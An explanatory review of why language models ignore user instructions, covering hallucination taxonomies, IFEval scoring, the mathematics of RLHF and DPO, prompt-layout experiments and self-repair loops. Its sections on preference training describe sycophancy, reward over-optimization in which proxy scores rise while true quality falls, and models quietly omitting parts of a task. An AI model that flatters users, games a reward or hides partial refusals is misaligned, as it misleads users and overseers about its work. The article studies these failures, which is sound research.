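# Keeping language model outputs consistent with user instructions: prompting, preference training and reliability under pressure

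## What it means for an output to ignore an instruction

A language model is a program that continues text. Most people use one as an assistant: they type an instruction (some papers say "command") and the model writes a reply. The reply can be fluent and true without following the instruction. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A user asks for a Spanish translation of the English question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies, "The capital of France is Paris." The answer is correct, but the model did not translate the question.

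Huang and colleagues classify this error as a hallucination, the field's word for plausible output that is wrong or unsupported, and distinguish two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or has no support in it, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or contradicts itself, and it has three types. Instruction inconsistency, the translation case, is output that departs from the instruction, whether or not its facts are right. Context inconsistency is output that departs from material supplied with the instruction, such as a summary that moves the source of the Nile from the Great Lakes region to a mountain range. Logical inconsistency is output that contradicts itself, as when a model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. Because one reply can contain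 several of these errors, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which still uses the survey's types, treats each as a separate yes-or-no test.

A model can ignore an instruction by doing a different task from the one requested, or by attempting the right task but missing a stated requirement of format, length, subject or tone. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a scheme of eleven hallucination types, calls the first task type inconsistency and the second task requirement inconsistency. It matches the second type to what other researchers call instruction-following failure. A model that is told to add up a list of numbers but returns the list with the duplicates removed has done a different task. The Paris reply is another example of this type. A correct Spanish translation in capital letters would be an example of the second type if the user had asked for lower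 case.

Researchers disagree about whether ignoring an instruction counts as hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, reserve the word for output that implies a false claim about a reference world, such as a source document, a database or the actual world. On that definition the Paris reply contains no hallucination, because its only claim is true. For models that act on web pages and other software, they list instruction-following errors separately, described as "Correct beliefs, goal ignored". *FilBench* (2025), a test of Filipino language ability, also counts the two separately. Of 100 text-generation failures by GPT-4o, it attributes 34 to poor instruction following and 19 to hallucination. *HalluScan* (2026) treats "instruction hallucination" as a separate category and notes that it has been studied less than the others. Kim, Gal and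 colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that a hallucination must be a confident error. They accept that an output can be wrong because it departs from an instruction as well as because it departs from the facts, so their definition could include the Paris reply.

Whether ignored instructions are called hallucinations matters in practice, because they need different fixes from factual errors. Adding a reference work to the prompt may correct a factual error, but it won't help a model that answers a question it should have translated. A single "hallucination rate" that combines the two can fall by half while instruction following stays the same.

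### How a model comes to follow instructions

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. Huang and colleagues describe the result as a completion machine. At this stage, the request to translate is only more text to continue. Because an answer often follows a question in ordinary writing, "The capital of France is Paris." is a natural continuation of the user's prompt. The model writes its reply one token at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. Most systems add some randomness to this choice, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next.

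Two later stages of training turn the text-completion model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which outputs they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it continues a text, so compliance is a learned tendency rather than a built-in rule. RLHF rewards the kinds of outputs people preferred, which usually, but not always, follow the instruction.

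The text that the model reads also has labelled parts. A developer or operator can place a system message before the user's messages to set the assistant's role and the language of its replies. When the two conflict, the system message normally takes precedence. A rule that determines whose instructions take precedence is called an instruction hierarchy. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's rule, the Chain of Command, as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, gives the order from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The model has to be trained to follow this order, as with all of the assistant's behaviour.

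### Five causes that look alike from outside

Suppose the user has only the Paris reply to go on. At least five different things could have produced it.

The model may have misread the instruction, for example by taking a quoted sentence for the request itself. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) examines models that keep using the meaning they learned for a logical operator in training, even when the prompt gives it a new one. Misreading can also start with a vague request from the user. Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Alignment*, describe models that settle on a default reading of such a request without asking, and models that lose track of an instruction given much earlier in a long text.

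A model may also ignore an instruction because it cannot carry it out. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) found the survey's textbook error in real translation tests. They asked three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model to translate English sentences, with and without a note on audience and tone. The smallest, with 4 billion weights, sometimes answered a question instead of translating it, and more often wrote in the wrong language. For Javanese, adding the note raised such failures from 7% of outputs to 45.5%, while the models with 12 and 27 billion weights stayed below 0.6% in either condition. Merx and colleagues suggest that the extra information was too much for the small model's limited command of languages. But "cannot" seems a little too strong, because when they trained the small model on outputs of the largest, using only Ukrainian, its failures in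 Javanese dropped to 7.6%, so it must already have had much of the Javanese it needed.

A third possibility is that the model put another goal ahead of the instruction. RLHF rewards outputs that people like, and Huang and colleagues describe sycophancy, a tendency to please the human judge at the expense of truth, as one known result. The same tendency can lead a model to ignore an instruction. A user who asks for a harsh review of a poem may get compliments, because compliments scored well in training. A direct, helpful-looking answer about Paris could have a similar cause.

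An output can also depart from a user's instruction because the model is following someone else's. If the operator of a geography quiz has written a system message telling the model to answer every question briefly in English, the Paris reply is correct, but a user who cannot see that message will think it is a mistake.

Finally, the model may have declined. An open refusal is easy to recognise, but a model can also decline in part by leaving out a section, which then looks like carelessness. Huang and colleagues limit instruction inconsistency to unintentional departures from harmless instructions, so they exclude deviations made for safety. Other schemes define the category differently. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, has a category of "instruction unfollowing" that includes ignored instructions, broken formats, missing sections and refusals without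 a valid reason. Counting these together helps to find problems but is much less useful for fixing them.

Ignoring a user's instruction is an error if the model misread it, couldn't follow it, or sacrificed it for another goal. It is intended behavior if the model was obeying the operator, and a refusal is right or wrong depending on its reason. Telling these cases apart takes more than one output. Kim and colleagues propose a test for factual questions that carries over fairly well, which is to reword the request several times without adding hints and see whether any version succeeds. If one does, the model was able to do the task and the original wording was part of the problem. If none does, inability is more likely but not certain, because another rewording might have worked. In their experiments, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases. The test can't distinguish a misread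 instruction from one sacrificed for another goal, and finding a conflicting system message requires reading the full input.

There are three ways to fix an ignored instruction, and the right one depends on the cause. A user or developer can change the prompt, which takes little effort and suits a misreading. A developer can change the model's weights through further training, which can supply a missing skill or alter the balance between goals. A system can also check the finished output and reject, repair or retry a reply that fails. Merx and colleagues put the note on audience in the prompt, changed the weights with the follow-up training, and used another language model to flag outputs that were in the wrong language or contained no translation. They used the flags only for measurement, but a working product could use them to trigger a second attempt.

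### How researchers measure compliance

Human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses short programs called checkers instead of human readers. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more constraints, which are requirements that an output either meets or does not meet. There are 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum or maximum number of words, a forbidden keyword, a number of bullet points, or a reply entirely in a given language, and each type has its own checker. To build the prompts, the researchers added one to three random constraints to a basic request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and then edited the results by hand.

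Checkers match text literally, so if a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks make the check fail. IFEval therefore reports a strict score, based on the reply as written, and a loose score, which counts the instruction as followed if any of eight versions of the reply passes. These versions are the original and the seven made by removing one or more of the following: the bold and italic marks, the first line, and the last line.

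In an invented example, a prompt asks for an email of at most 50 words inviting colleagues to a picnic, without commas and ending with the exact phrase "See you there." The model writes a 48-word invitation that contains no comma and ends as required, but puts the line "Sure, here it is:" before it, which adds a comma and brings the output to 52 words.

| | Strict scoring | Loose scoring |
|---|---|---|
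| At most 50 words | not met (52 words) | met (48 words) |
| No commas | not met | met |
| Ends with "See you there." | met | met |
| Accuracy per constraint | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Accuracy per prompt | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Loose scoring doesn't penalize the opening line, and most users wouldn't either. It also passes a reply that is actually 52 words long, the kind of false positive Zhou and colleagues warn about. Each constraint may pass on a different version of the reply, so a reply can earn full loose marks even when no single version meets every constraint.

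Accuracy per constraint counts each constraint separately, while accuracy per prompt counts a prompt as a success only if the reply meets all its constraints. The two measures can differ widely. If a model answers three prompts with three constraints each and misses three constraints in total, its accuracy per constraint is 67%. It fully satisfies two of the three prompts if all the misses fall in one prompt, and none if each prompt has one miss. Accuracy per prompt is the relevant measure for someone who needs every constraint met. In 2023, under strict scoring, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints and fully satisfied 76.9% of the prompts. Recent models score near the maximum, although their scores fall when researchers reword the prompts. Papers label the measures differently. Zhou and colleagues use "instruction-level" for accuracy per constraint, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning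 for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses the abbreviation for "instruction" to label accuracy per prompt.

A checker tests only the parts of a request that it was written to measure. The reply "See you there." would pass every constraint in the picnic prompt without inviting anyone. IFEval's language checker would catch the English reply about Paris, but it would pass "La capital de Francia es París", which is in Spanish but isn't a translation. No short program can decide whether a text has a funny tone, which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of a requirement without a clear standard.

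When code cannot check whether an output follows an instruction, researchers use judge models, which are language models that score another model's output. FollowBench, a benchmark with constraints on content, situation, style and format, relies on judge models, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning* uses FollowBench to test instructions that code cannot verify. Judge models can also make mistakes. Merx and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with native speakers' ratings of how well translations suited the stated purpose, and found a correlation of 0.82 for French but only 0.54 for Khmer. Xu and colleagues trained a model to label hallucinations by type. It recognised 86% of the outputs with repetitive or disjointed text and 44% of those with a missed requirement, even though most of the errors in the test set had started out as deliberate insertions into correct text.

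### Pressure

Most of these measurements use one clear request in a fresh conversation. Pressure is any change in the setting that makes an instruction harder to follow, even though the instruction still applies. To measure its effect, researchers have to score the same model with and without the change, because a low score under pressure may only mean that the model could not do the task without the pressure either.

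Several kinds of pressure can affect whether a model follows the picnic email's instructions. The user might reword the request, changing "at most 50 words" to "keep it under 51". The number of constraints might grow from three to ten. Instructions might conflict, as when a system message demands a formal letter of at least 200 words. The conversation might run for twenty turns before the user asks for a second invitation and expects the ban on commas to still apply. A decline in compliance with a standing instruction over a long conversation is called instruction drift. The user might also wrongly complain that the email contains a comma and demand a revision, and the model might then rewrite a correct email into one that breaks the rules.

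## Theory: what preference training rewards

An instruction affects RLHF only through the people who compare outputs. If they choose a reply that breaks the instruction, the reward model learns to score such replies highly and the assistant learns to write them. In an invented example, a user asks for a description of a walking route in at most 50 words. Reply A keeps to the limit. Reply B runs to 80 words and adds a note on the views and a place to eat. For simplicity, the model writes only these two replies, and before preference training it writes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3.

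### From comparisons to the best policy

Most preference training starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply y a reward r(y), a single number, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(B) − r(A))

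The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any difference in reward into a probability. If A has a reward of 1.0 and B has 1.5, raters choose B about 62% of the time. This preference is mild, since almost four in ten raters still choose A, the reply that obeys.

Nobody can observe these rewards, so developers train a reward model to infer them from recorded choices. The standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, appears in the account by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For each comparison it is

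−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the winner well above the loser, and large when it scores the loser well above the winner. If B wins 62% of many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when B scores 0.5 higher. The formula has no separate term for the word limit, which is only part of the text given to the raters and the reward model.

Developers then train the assistant to earn a high reward without moving far from the model they started with, usually the SFT model. Researchers call a model's probabilities over replies its policy, and the starting model's probabilities the reference policy. Writing p(y) for the first and ref(y) for the second, the aim is to maximize

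average reward − β × KL(p, ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[p(y)/ref(y)] over replies y drawn from p. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. A larger β means a larger penalty for differing from ref.

The best policy has an exact formula. Both terms are averages over replies drawn from p, so the objective is the average of r(y) − β log[p(y)/ref(y)]. Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimize, the average of log[p(y) / (ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The values of ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum, Z, makes them a proper set of probabilities. The expression then equals the KL divergence between p and those probabilities, minus log Z, which p cannot change. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies match, so the best policy is

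p(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In the example, training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.5 the multiplier is about 2.7, and the probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.54. At β = 0.1 it is about 148, and the probability rises to 0.98. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. The results differ because β scales the penalty for changing the probabilities. Raising the probability of B to 0.98 increases the average reward by 0.34. The penalty for that change is 0.11 at β = 0.1, well below the gain, but 0.56 at β = 0.5, which exceeds it.

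A mild preference for the richer reply has made the model almost certain to disobey. In this example, the model writes B 62% of the time, matching the 62% preference, only at a β of about 0.37. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes the mismatch to the reference policy, whose biases carry over into the trained model. In the extreme case, called "preference collapse", the trained model drops the minority's choice altogether.

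### Training without a reward model

The formula for the best policy is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. RLHF therefore approaches the best policy by trial and error, with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this, which they named direct preference optimization (DPO). Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

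r(y) = β log[p(y)/ref(y)] + β log Z

Since log Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, it cancels from the gap between two rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log[p(winner)/ref(winner)] − β log[p(loser)/ref(loser)])

The language model can compute every probability in this expression, so developers can train it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without using a separate reward model or sampling new replies during training.

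The 50-word example gives the same result. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises the probability of B from 0.30 to 0.985 and lowers that of A from 0.70 to 0.015. The two terms in the loss are then 0.12 and −0.38. The gap between them is 0.5, which corresponds to raters choosing B 62% of the time. With a smaller β, the probabilities have to change more to match the same preference.

DPO does not train a separate reward model, but the policy still contains an implicit reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why this implicit reward can generalize less well to new prompts and replies than a separate reward model. The choice between the two methods may therefore affect how well a preference learned on one wording carries over to another, even though both have the same optimum in theory.

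### Can raters reverse the result?

The example assumes a fixed reward that matches the raters and an optimization that reaches its best policy. Neither assumption holds exactly, because reward models learn from limited data and developers usually stop training well before any theoretical optimum. DPO can also err in the other direction. Datasets often have only one judgment per pair, in which case the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, because the data contain no 62% split to limit the gap.

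A more hopeful reply, under the same assumptions, is that developers can tell raters to penalize responses that break instructions. If that swaps the two rewards, raters choose A 62% of the time, and by the same mathematics, training pushes the model towards following instructions.

| β | Probability of B if raters lean to B | Probability of B if raters lean to A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
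| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.003 |

This requires raters to notice that B is too long, which in practice means counting words, and to mark it down even though it is more pleasant to read. They have to do this even for small violations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why, with a result that applies to any unwanted behaviour. Under weak optimization (a large β), the behaviour spreads if replies that show it earn more reward on average. Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring replies dominate, so a few that show the behaviour can spread it even if such replies earn less on average.

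Suppose that nine in ten over-long replies are only slightly too long, and each beats the short reply 60% of the time. The tenth is absurdly long and loses 99% of the time. The over-long replies then have a lower average reward than the short one. Weak optimization therefore makes them rarer, but strong optimization makes them more common, because the model can drop the absurd reply and concentrate on the nine that raters usually prefer to the short one. Penalizing only the flagrant cases is therefore not enough to prevent over-long replies.

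A good starting model doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification almost vanishes when the reference policy hardly ever shows the behaviour, but this can fail when optimization is strong. If the model in the example had started by writing B only 1% of the time, with raters leaning to B as before, it would end up writing B 3% of the time with β = 0.5 (weaker optimization) and 60% of the time with β = 0.1 (stronger optimization).

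The reward model must also learn that the penalty depends on the prompt. An 80-word reply should lose when the limit is 50 words but may win when there is no limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) teaches this by adding a length limit to the prompt of an existing comparison, so that the original winner breaks the limit and becomes the loser. Current reward models have only partly learned this dependence on the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four replies in different styles and writes a prompt to match each style. Three reward models from the Skywork series averaged between 65% and 70% across chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

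### Over-optimization

In the 50-word example, the reward matched the raters' preferences, but those preferences were the problem. A second problem arises when the reward model is wrong about what raters prefer. Training can then lead to over-optimization, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a model with two common outputs, each with a probability of 49%, and a rare one with a probability of 2%. The true acceptability of the common outputs is 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, and that of the rare output is 0.4. The reward gives 60% weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, and the rare output has enough of that feature to score highest. A check on ordinary samples would show that the reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but training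 then shifts probability to the rare output, which is the least acceptable of the three.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in the setting of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons that this model had labelled. They then optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

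The gold reward under best-of-n followed the curve d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is lost by d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. If a proxy were just the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, optimizing it would bring smaller gains than the proxy indicated but never a decline. Because the gold reward did decline, real proxies must have errors that optimization selects for.

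DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods well.

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but it is limited. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward reached at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*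 (2026) covers a case where the penalty can fail completely. When rewards have heavy tails, the probability of extremely high scores falls only slowly as the scores rise. A policy can then put a little probability on outputs with those scores and raise its measured reward without limit while the KL divergence stays small.

How far is it safe to optimize? Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at most

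√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. A developer who lowers β without collecting far more comparisons is asking the reward model for distinctions that it never had the evidence to learn.

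Aouad and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 in their experiments, with a reward model of 70 billion weights as the gold standard. The best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely, even after noise had flipped a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. They have not yet tested the rule with human raters, and they reselected and reweighted existing samples rather than training a policy.

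### Length and agreement

Raters in the example lean towards the longer reply, and the evidence suggests that raters usually do. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects studies showing that longer replies win disproportionately often in preference data and that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew. This preference can be harmful where accuracy matters. In a test on clinical questions, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning replies were systematically longer and tended to be rated less safe.

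The theory predicts longer answers at smaller β, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found this pattern in models trained with DPO at β = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. On average, the models' answers were longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data, which looks more like over-optimization than faithful copying of raters' preference for detail.

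Recent work shows that training can improve a model's answers without making them longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, using a common form of reinforcement learning. Its average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to discourage padding, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

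Reward models should take some account of length because, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes, thorough answers are often better, and users sometimes ask for them. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer reply. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some leading reward models now overcorrect and penalize length. A general penalty might help a model keep to the 50-word limit, but it would hurt a user who asks for at least 500 words.

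Sycophancy works in much the same way, with agreement in place of length. A rater may prefer a reply that supports the user's view because it feels kinder, or because the rater shares the same mistaken belief. Accounts from deployed systems, such as OpenAI's of the GPT-4o update that it rolled back in 2025, fit this explanation, but the effect of the reward can't be separated from that of the training method in these accounts. To test the reward's effect directly, Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts containing a user's false belief by whether a reward model gave more reward to agreement or to correction, and then applied best-of-n sampling. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. Because the optimization was the same in both groups, the direction of the change depended on which kind of reply the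 reward model favoured.

### Direction and frequency

Given the reward gap, the reference policy and β, the theory can show that a failure is possible and which way training will push. It cannot be used to calculate how often the gap has the wrong sign on real prompts. Shapira and colleagues found such a gap on roughly 30 to 40% of their prompts. But they added the false beliefs themselves and instructed a model to write equal numbers of agreeing and correcting replies, so the figure describes reward models under test conditions, not how often an assistant flatters its users. For a word limit, the frequency depends on what developers told their raters and how carefully the raters counted, neither of which is part of the theory.

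## Experiments on prompts: wording, layout, restating and checking

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can reword the prompt, rearrange it, or check the reply and ask for another. Researchers test each change by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, so a consistent difference in compliance comes from the change.

### Wording, layout and placement

A model computes its reply from every token in the prompt, including words that a human reader would ignore. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a polite word ("please"), a random word ("banana") or an insult to the end of each of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects. Seven models had to answer in a single token. A random word lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 60.3% for GPT-5-nano and from 24.4% to 15.7% for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Polite words also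 lowered accuracy in five of the seven models.

Much of this fragility seems to come from the one-token limit. Shimgekar and colleagues tested five kinds of added word against the original prompt in each model, for 35 comparisons in all. Under the limit, 24 of the changes were statistically significant. When the models could answer freely, only four were, and chance alone would produce about two. GPT-5-nano's drop in accuracy with random words shrank from 4.4 points to 1.6. These figures measure whether answers were correct, not whether they followed an instruction, so they are only indirect evidence about compliance. They suggest that a stray word matters more when software asks a model for a single label than when someone asks for an email.

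Layout should not matter either, but it might. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, cites earlier work in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters moved accuracy by up to 76 points on some models. In Eliav's own experiment, which varied both the layout and the number of constraints, five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 constraints. Five constraints were always present: a range for the word count, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words, and checkers scored all of them.

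Eliav presented the same constraints as plain lines, continuous prose, a table or markdown (a notation for headings, bullets and bold type), and placed them either in the system message or at the start of the user's message. Each model was tested 20 times on every combination. The middle columns below give the share of essays that met every constraint, averaged over layouts and positions. The last column gives the change in accuracy per constraint when 160 constraints were moved from the system message to the user's message.

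| Model | 10 constraints | 20 | 40 | 80 | Effect of moving to user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | no clear change |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | −8.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | +5.1 points |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | −1.8 points |

The score can fall to near zero at 80 constraints even if each essay misses only a few of them. A model that met each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of ten constraints 60% of the time and all of 80 less than 2% of the time. Eliav advises redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 constraints, for example by splitting them across several turns or adding a checking step, but did not test whether splitting them helps.

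No layout was best for every model. The difference between markdown and plain text was mostly within about two points, and which did better often changed as the number of constraints grew. Qwen 35B was the clearest exception, scoring 4.8 points higher with plain text at 160 constraints. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a separate problem with prose and tables. With 40 constraints in prose, its accuracy per constraint was 18 points lower than with plain lines. Many of the failed replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the constraints.

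Eliav also varied the layout of a long reference document and asked the models for facts from it. With a document of about 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and between 82% and 87% from the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 87% correctly from plain text, its best layout, and 67% from markdown. Part of that gap came from non-answers, since three-quarters of Sonnet's wrong replies to the markdown version were statements that it had too little information.

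Moving the constraints had a larger effect than changing the layout in four of the five models, but it helped two models, hurt two and left one unchanged. The scores also don't reflect that the system message usually takes priority over the user's messages, which gives an operator a separate reason to use it.

### Repairing a first draft

A model can't change earlier words as it writes, but a second pass lets it compare the complete text with the instruction. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) describes this as a loop. A model writes a first reply, and a second step splits the instruction into separate constraints. A critic model then identifies the constraints that the reply fails to meet, and the first model revises the reply. The last two steps repeat until the critic finds no fault or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

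This example uses the picnic email again, with a tighter limit. The prompt is to write an invitation to a picnic on Friday at noon, in at most 15 words, without commas and ending with "See you there." The drafts below are invented.

| Version | At most 15 words | No commas | Ending | Invites to picnic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi everyone, please join us for a picnic in the park on Friday at noon. See you there." | not met (18) | not met | met | met |
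| "Please join us for a picnic in the park on Friday at noon." | met (13) | met | not met | met |
| "Join us for a picnic on Friday at noon. See you there." | met (12) | met | met | met |

The first revision fixes both faults but drops the closing phrase to save words. A procedure that repairs only once would send that version. The loop catches the new fault because the critic rechecks every constraint, including those the draft had already met. Checkers can assess the first three columns, but the last needs a judge model or a person.

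In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) of IBM measured how much repairing a model's replies improves compliance with instructions. They rebuilt 538 IFEval prompts to include up to ten constraints each and ran them on five open models. Depending on the model, the initial replies met 56% to 88% of the constraints when there were two, and 39% to 66% when there were ten. In Detect+Repair, the method that used the least compute, a judge model lists the violations and the original model rewrites the reply once. The best method generated five rewrites and kept the one that the judge scored highest. It raised accuracy per constraint by up to 7 points with two constraints and up to 4 points with ten.

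The judge limited these gains. It was right about 73% of the time, and often missed real violations or reported ones that weren't there. When Elder and colleagues used IFEval's checkers to choose among the rewrites instead, the best model's accuracy with ten constraints rose from 66% to 75%, compared with 70% when the judge chose. The model was therefore writing better replies than the judge selected. Developers should check constraints with a short program where possible.

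Other variations had smaller effects. Choosing among five rewrites of a draft worked better than choosing among five fresh replies, which supports the idea that revising is easier than starting again. Telling the model why it had broken a constraint made the repairs slightly worse. Elder and colleagues also checked whether the repaired replies still did the task. With ten constraints, 7 of the 538 replies no longer addressed the original question because of the repair.

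Models comply less as constraints accumulate, and Elder and colleagues attribute part of this decline to soft conflicts, which are pairs of constraints that are hard but not impossible to meet together, such as writing 300 words without repeating any. They had a model reply to each pair on its own and counted the replies that broke at least one of the two constraints. A prompt's score is the sum of these counts over all its pairs, divided by its number of constraints. The score averaged 0.24 for prompts with two constraints and 2.03 for prompts with ten.

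That rise is weaker evidence than it appears, because larger sets gave each constraint more partners to clash with, but the pairs themselves were no harder. A constraint has one partner in a set of two and nine in a set of ten, and the average score divided by the number of partners is about 0.23 at every size. The score also rises when a prompt includes a constraint that the model often breaks even without the others. The score can still warn a developer about a difficult prompt, because prompts with higher scores had lower compliance, although the correlation weakened from −0.79 with two constraints to −0.37 with ten.

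### Reasoning before the answer

Many models can write intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The model can use the trace to plan, for example by setting a word limit for each paragraph. The trace also puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the instruction and the answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, told models to reason step by step and scored only the final answers. Compliance on IFEval fell in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. The researchers reviewed the replies by hand and found that reasoning had helped with structure, such as valid JSON (a data format that software can read), and with unusual requests, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned the content but overlooked a simple limit, or when it added an explanation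 that was meant to help but broke a constraint.

Telling a model to reason changes the prompt as well as the process. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) kept the prompt the same by using models with a built-in reasoning mode that can be turned on or off. In five sizes of Qwen3, turning it on lowered the share of fully satisfied IFEval prompts by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. Some of those would probably have switched after any small change to the input, so the pattern across types of constraint is more informative than the number of switches.

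Reasoning raised accuracy by 5.3 points on constraints that apply to the reply as a whole, such as the number of words or the frequency of a letter. It lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on constraints on exact form, such as a ban on commas, an all-lowercase reply or a required closing phrase. In the picnic email, reasoning should make the model more likely to meet the word limit and less likely to meet the other two constraints.

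Senthil Kumar drew up these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 partly reflects how the groups were chosen. Applying the same groups to four of Tencent's Hunyuan models gives better evidence. Reasoning raised or did not change each model's overall score, unlike Qwen3's, but the split appeared again. Scores on whole-reply constraints rose by 11 to 20 points, while scores on exact-form constraints fell by 5 to 10.

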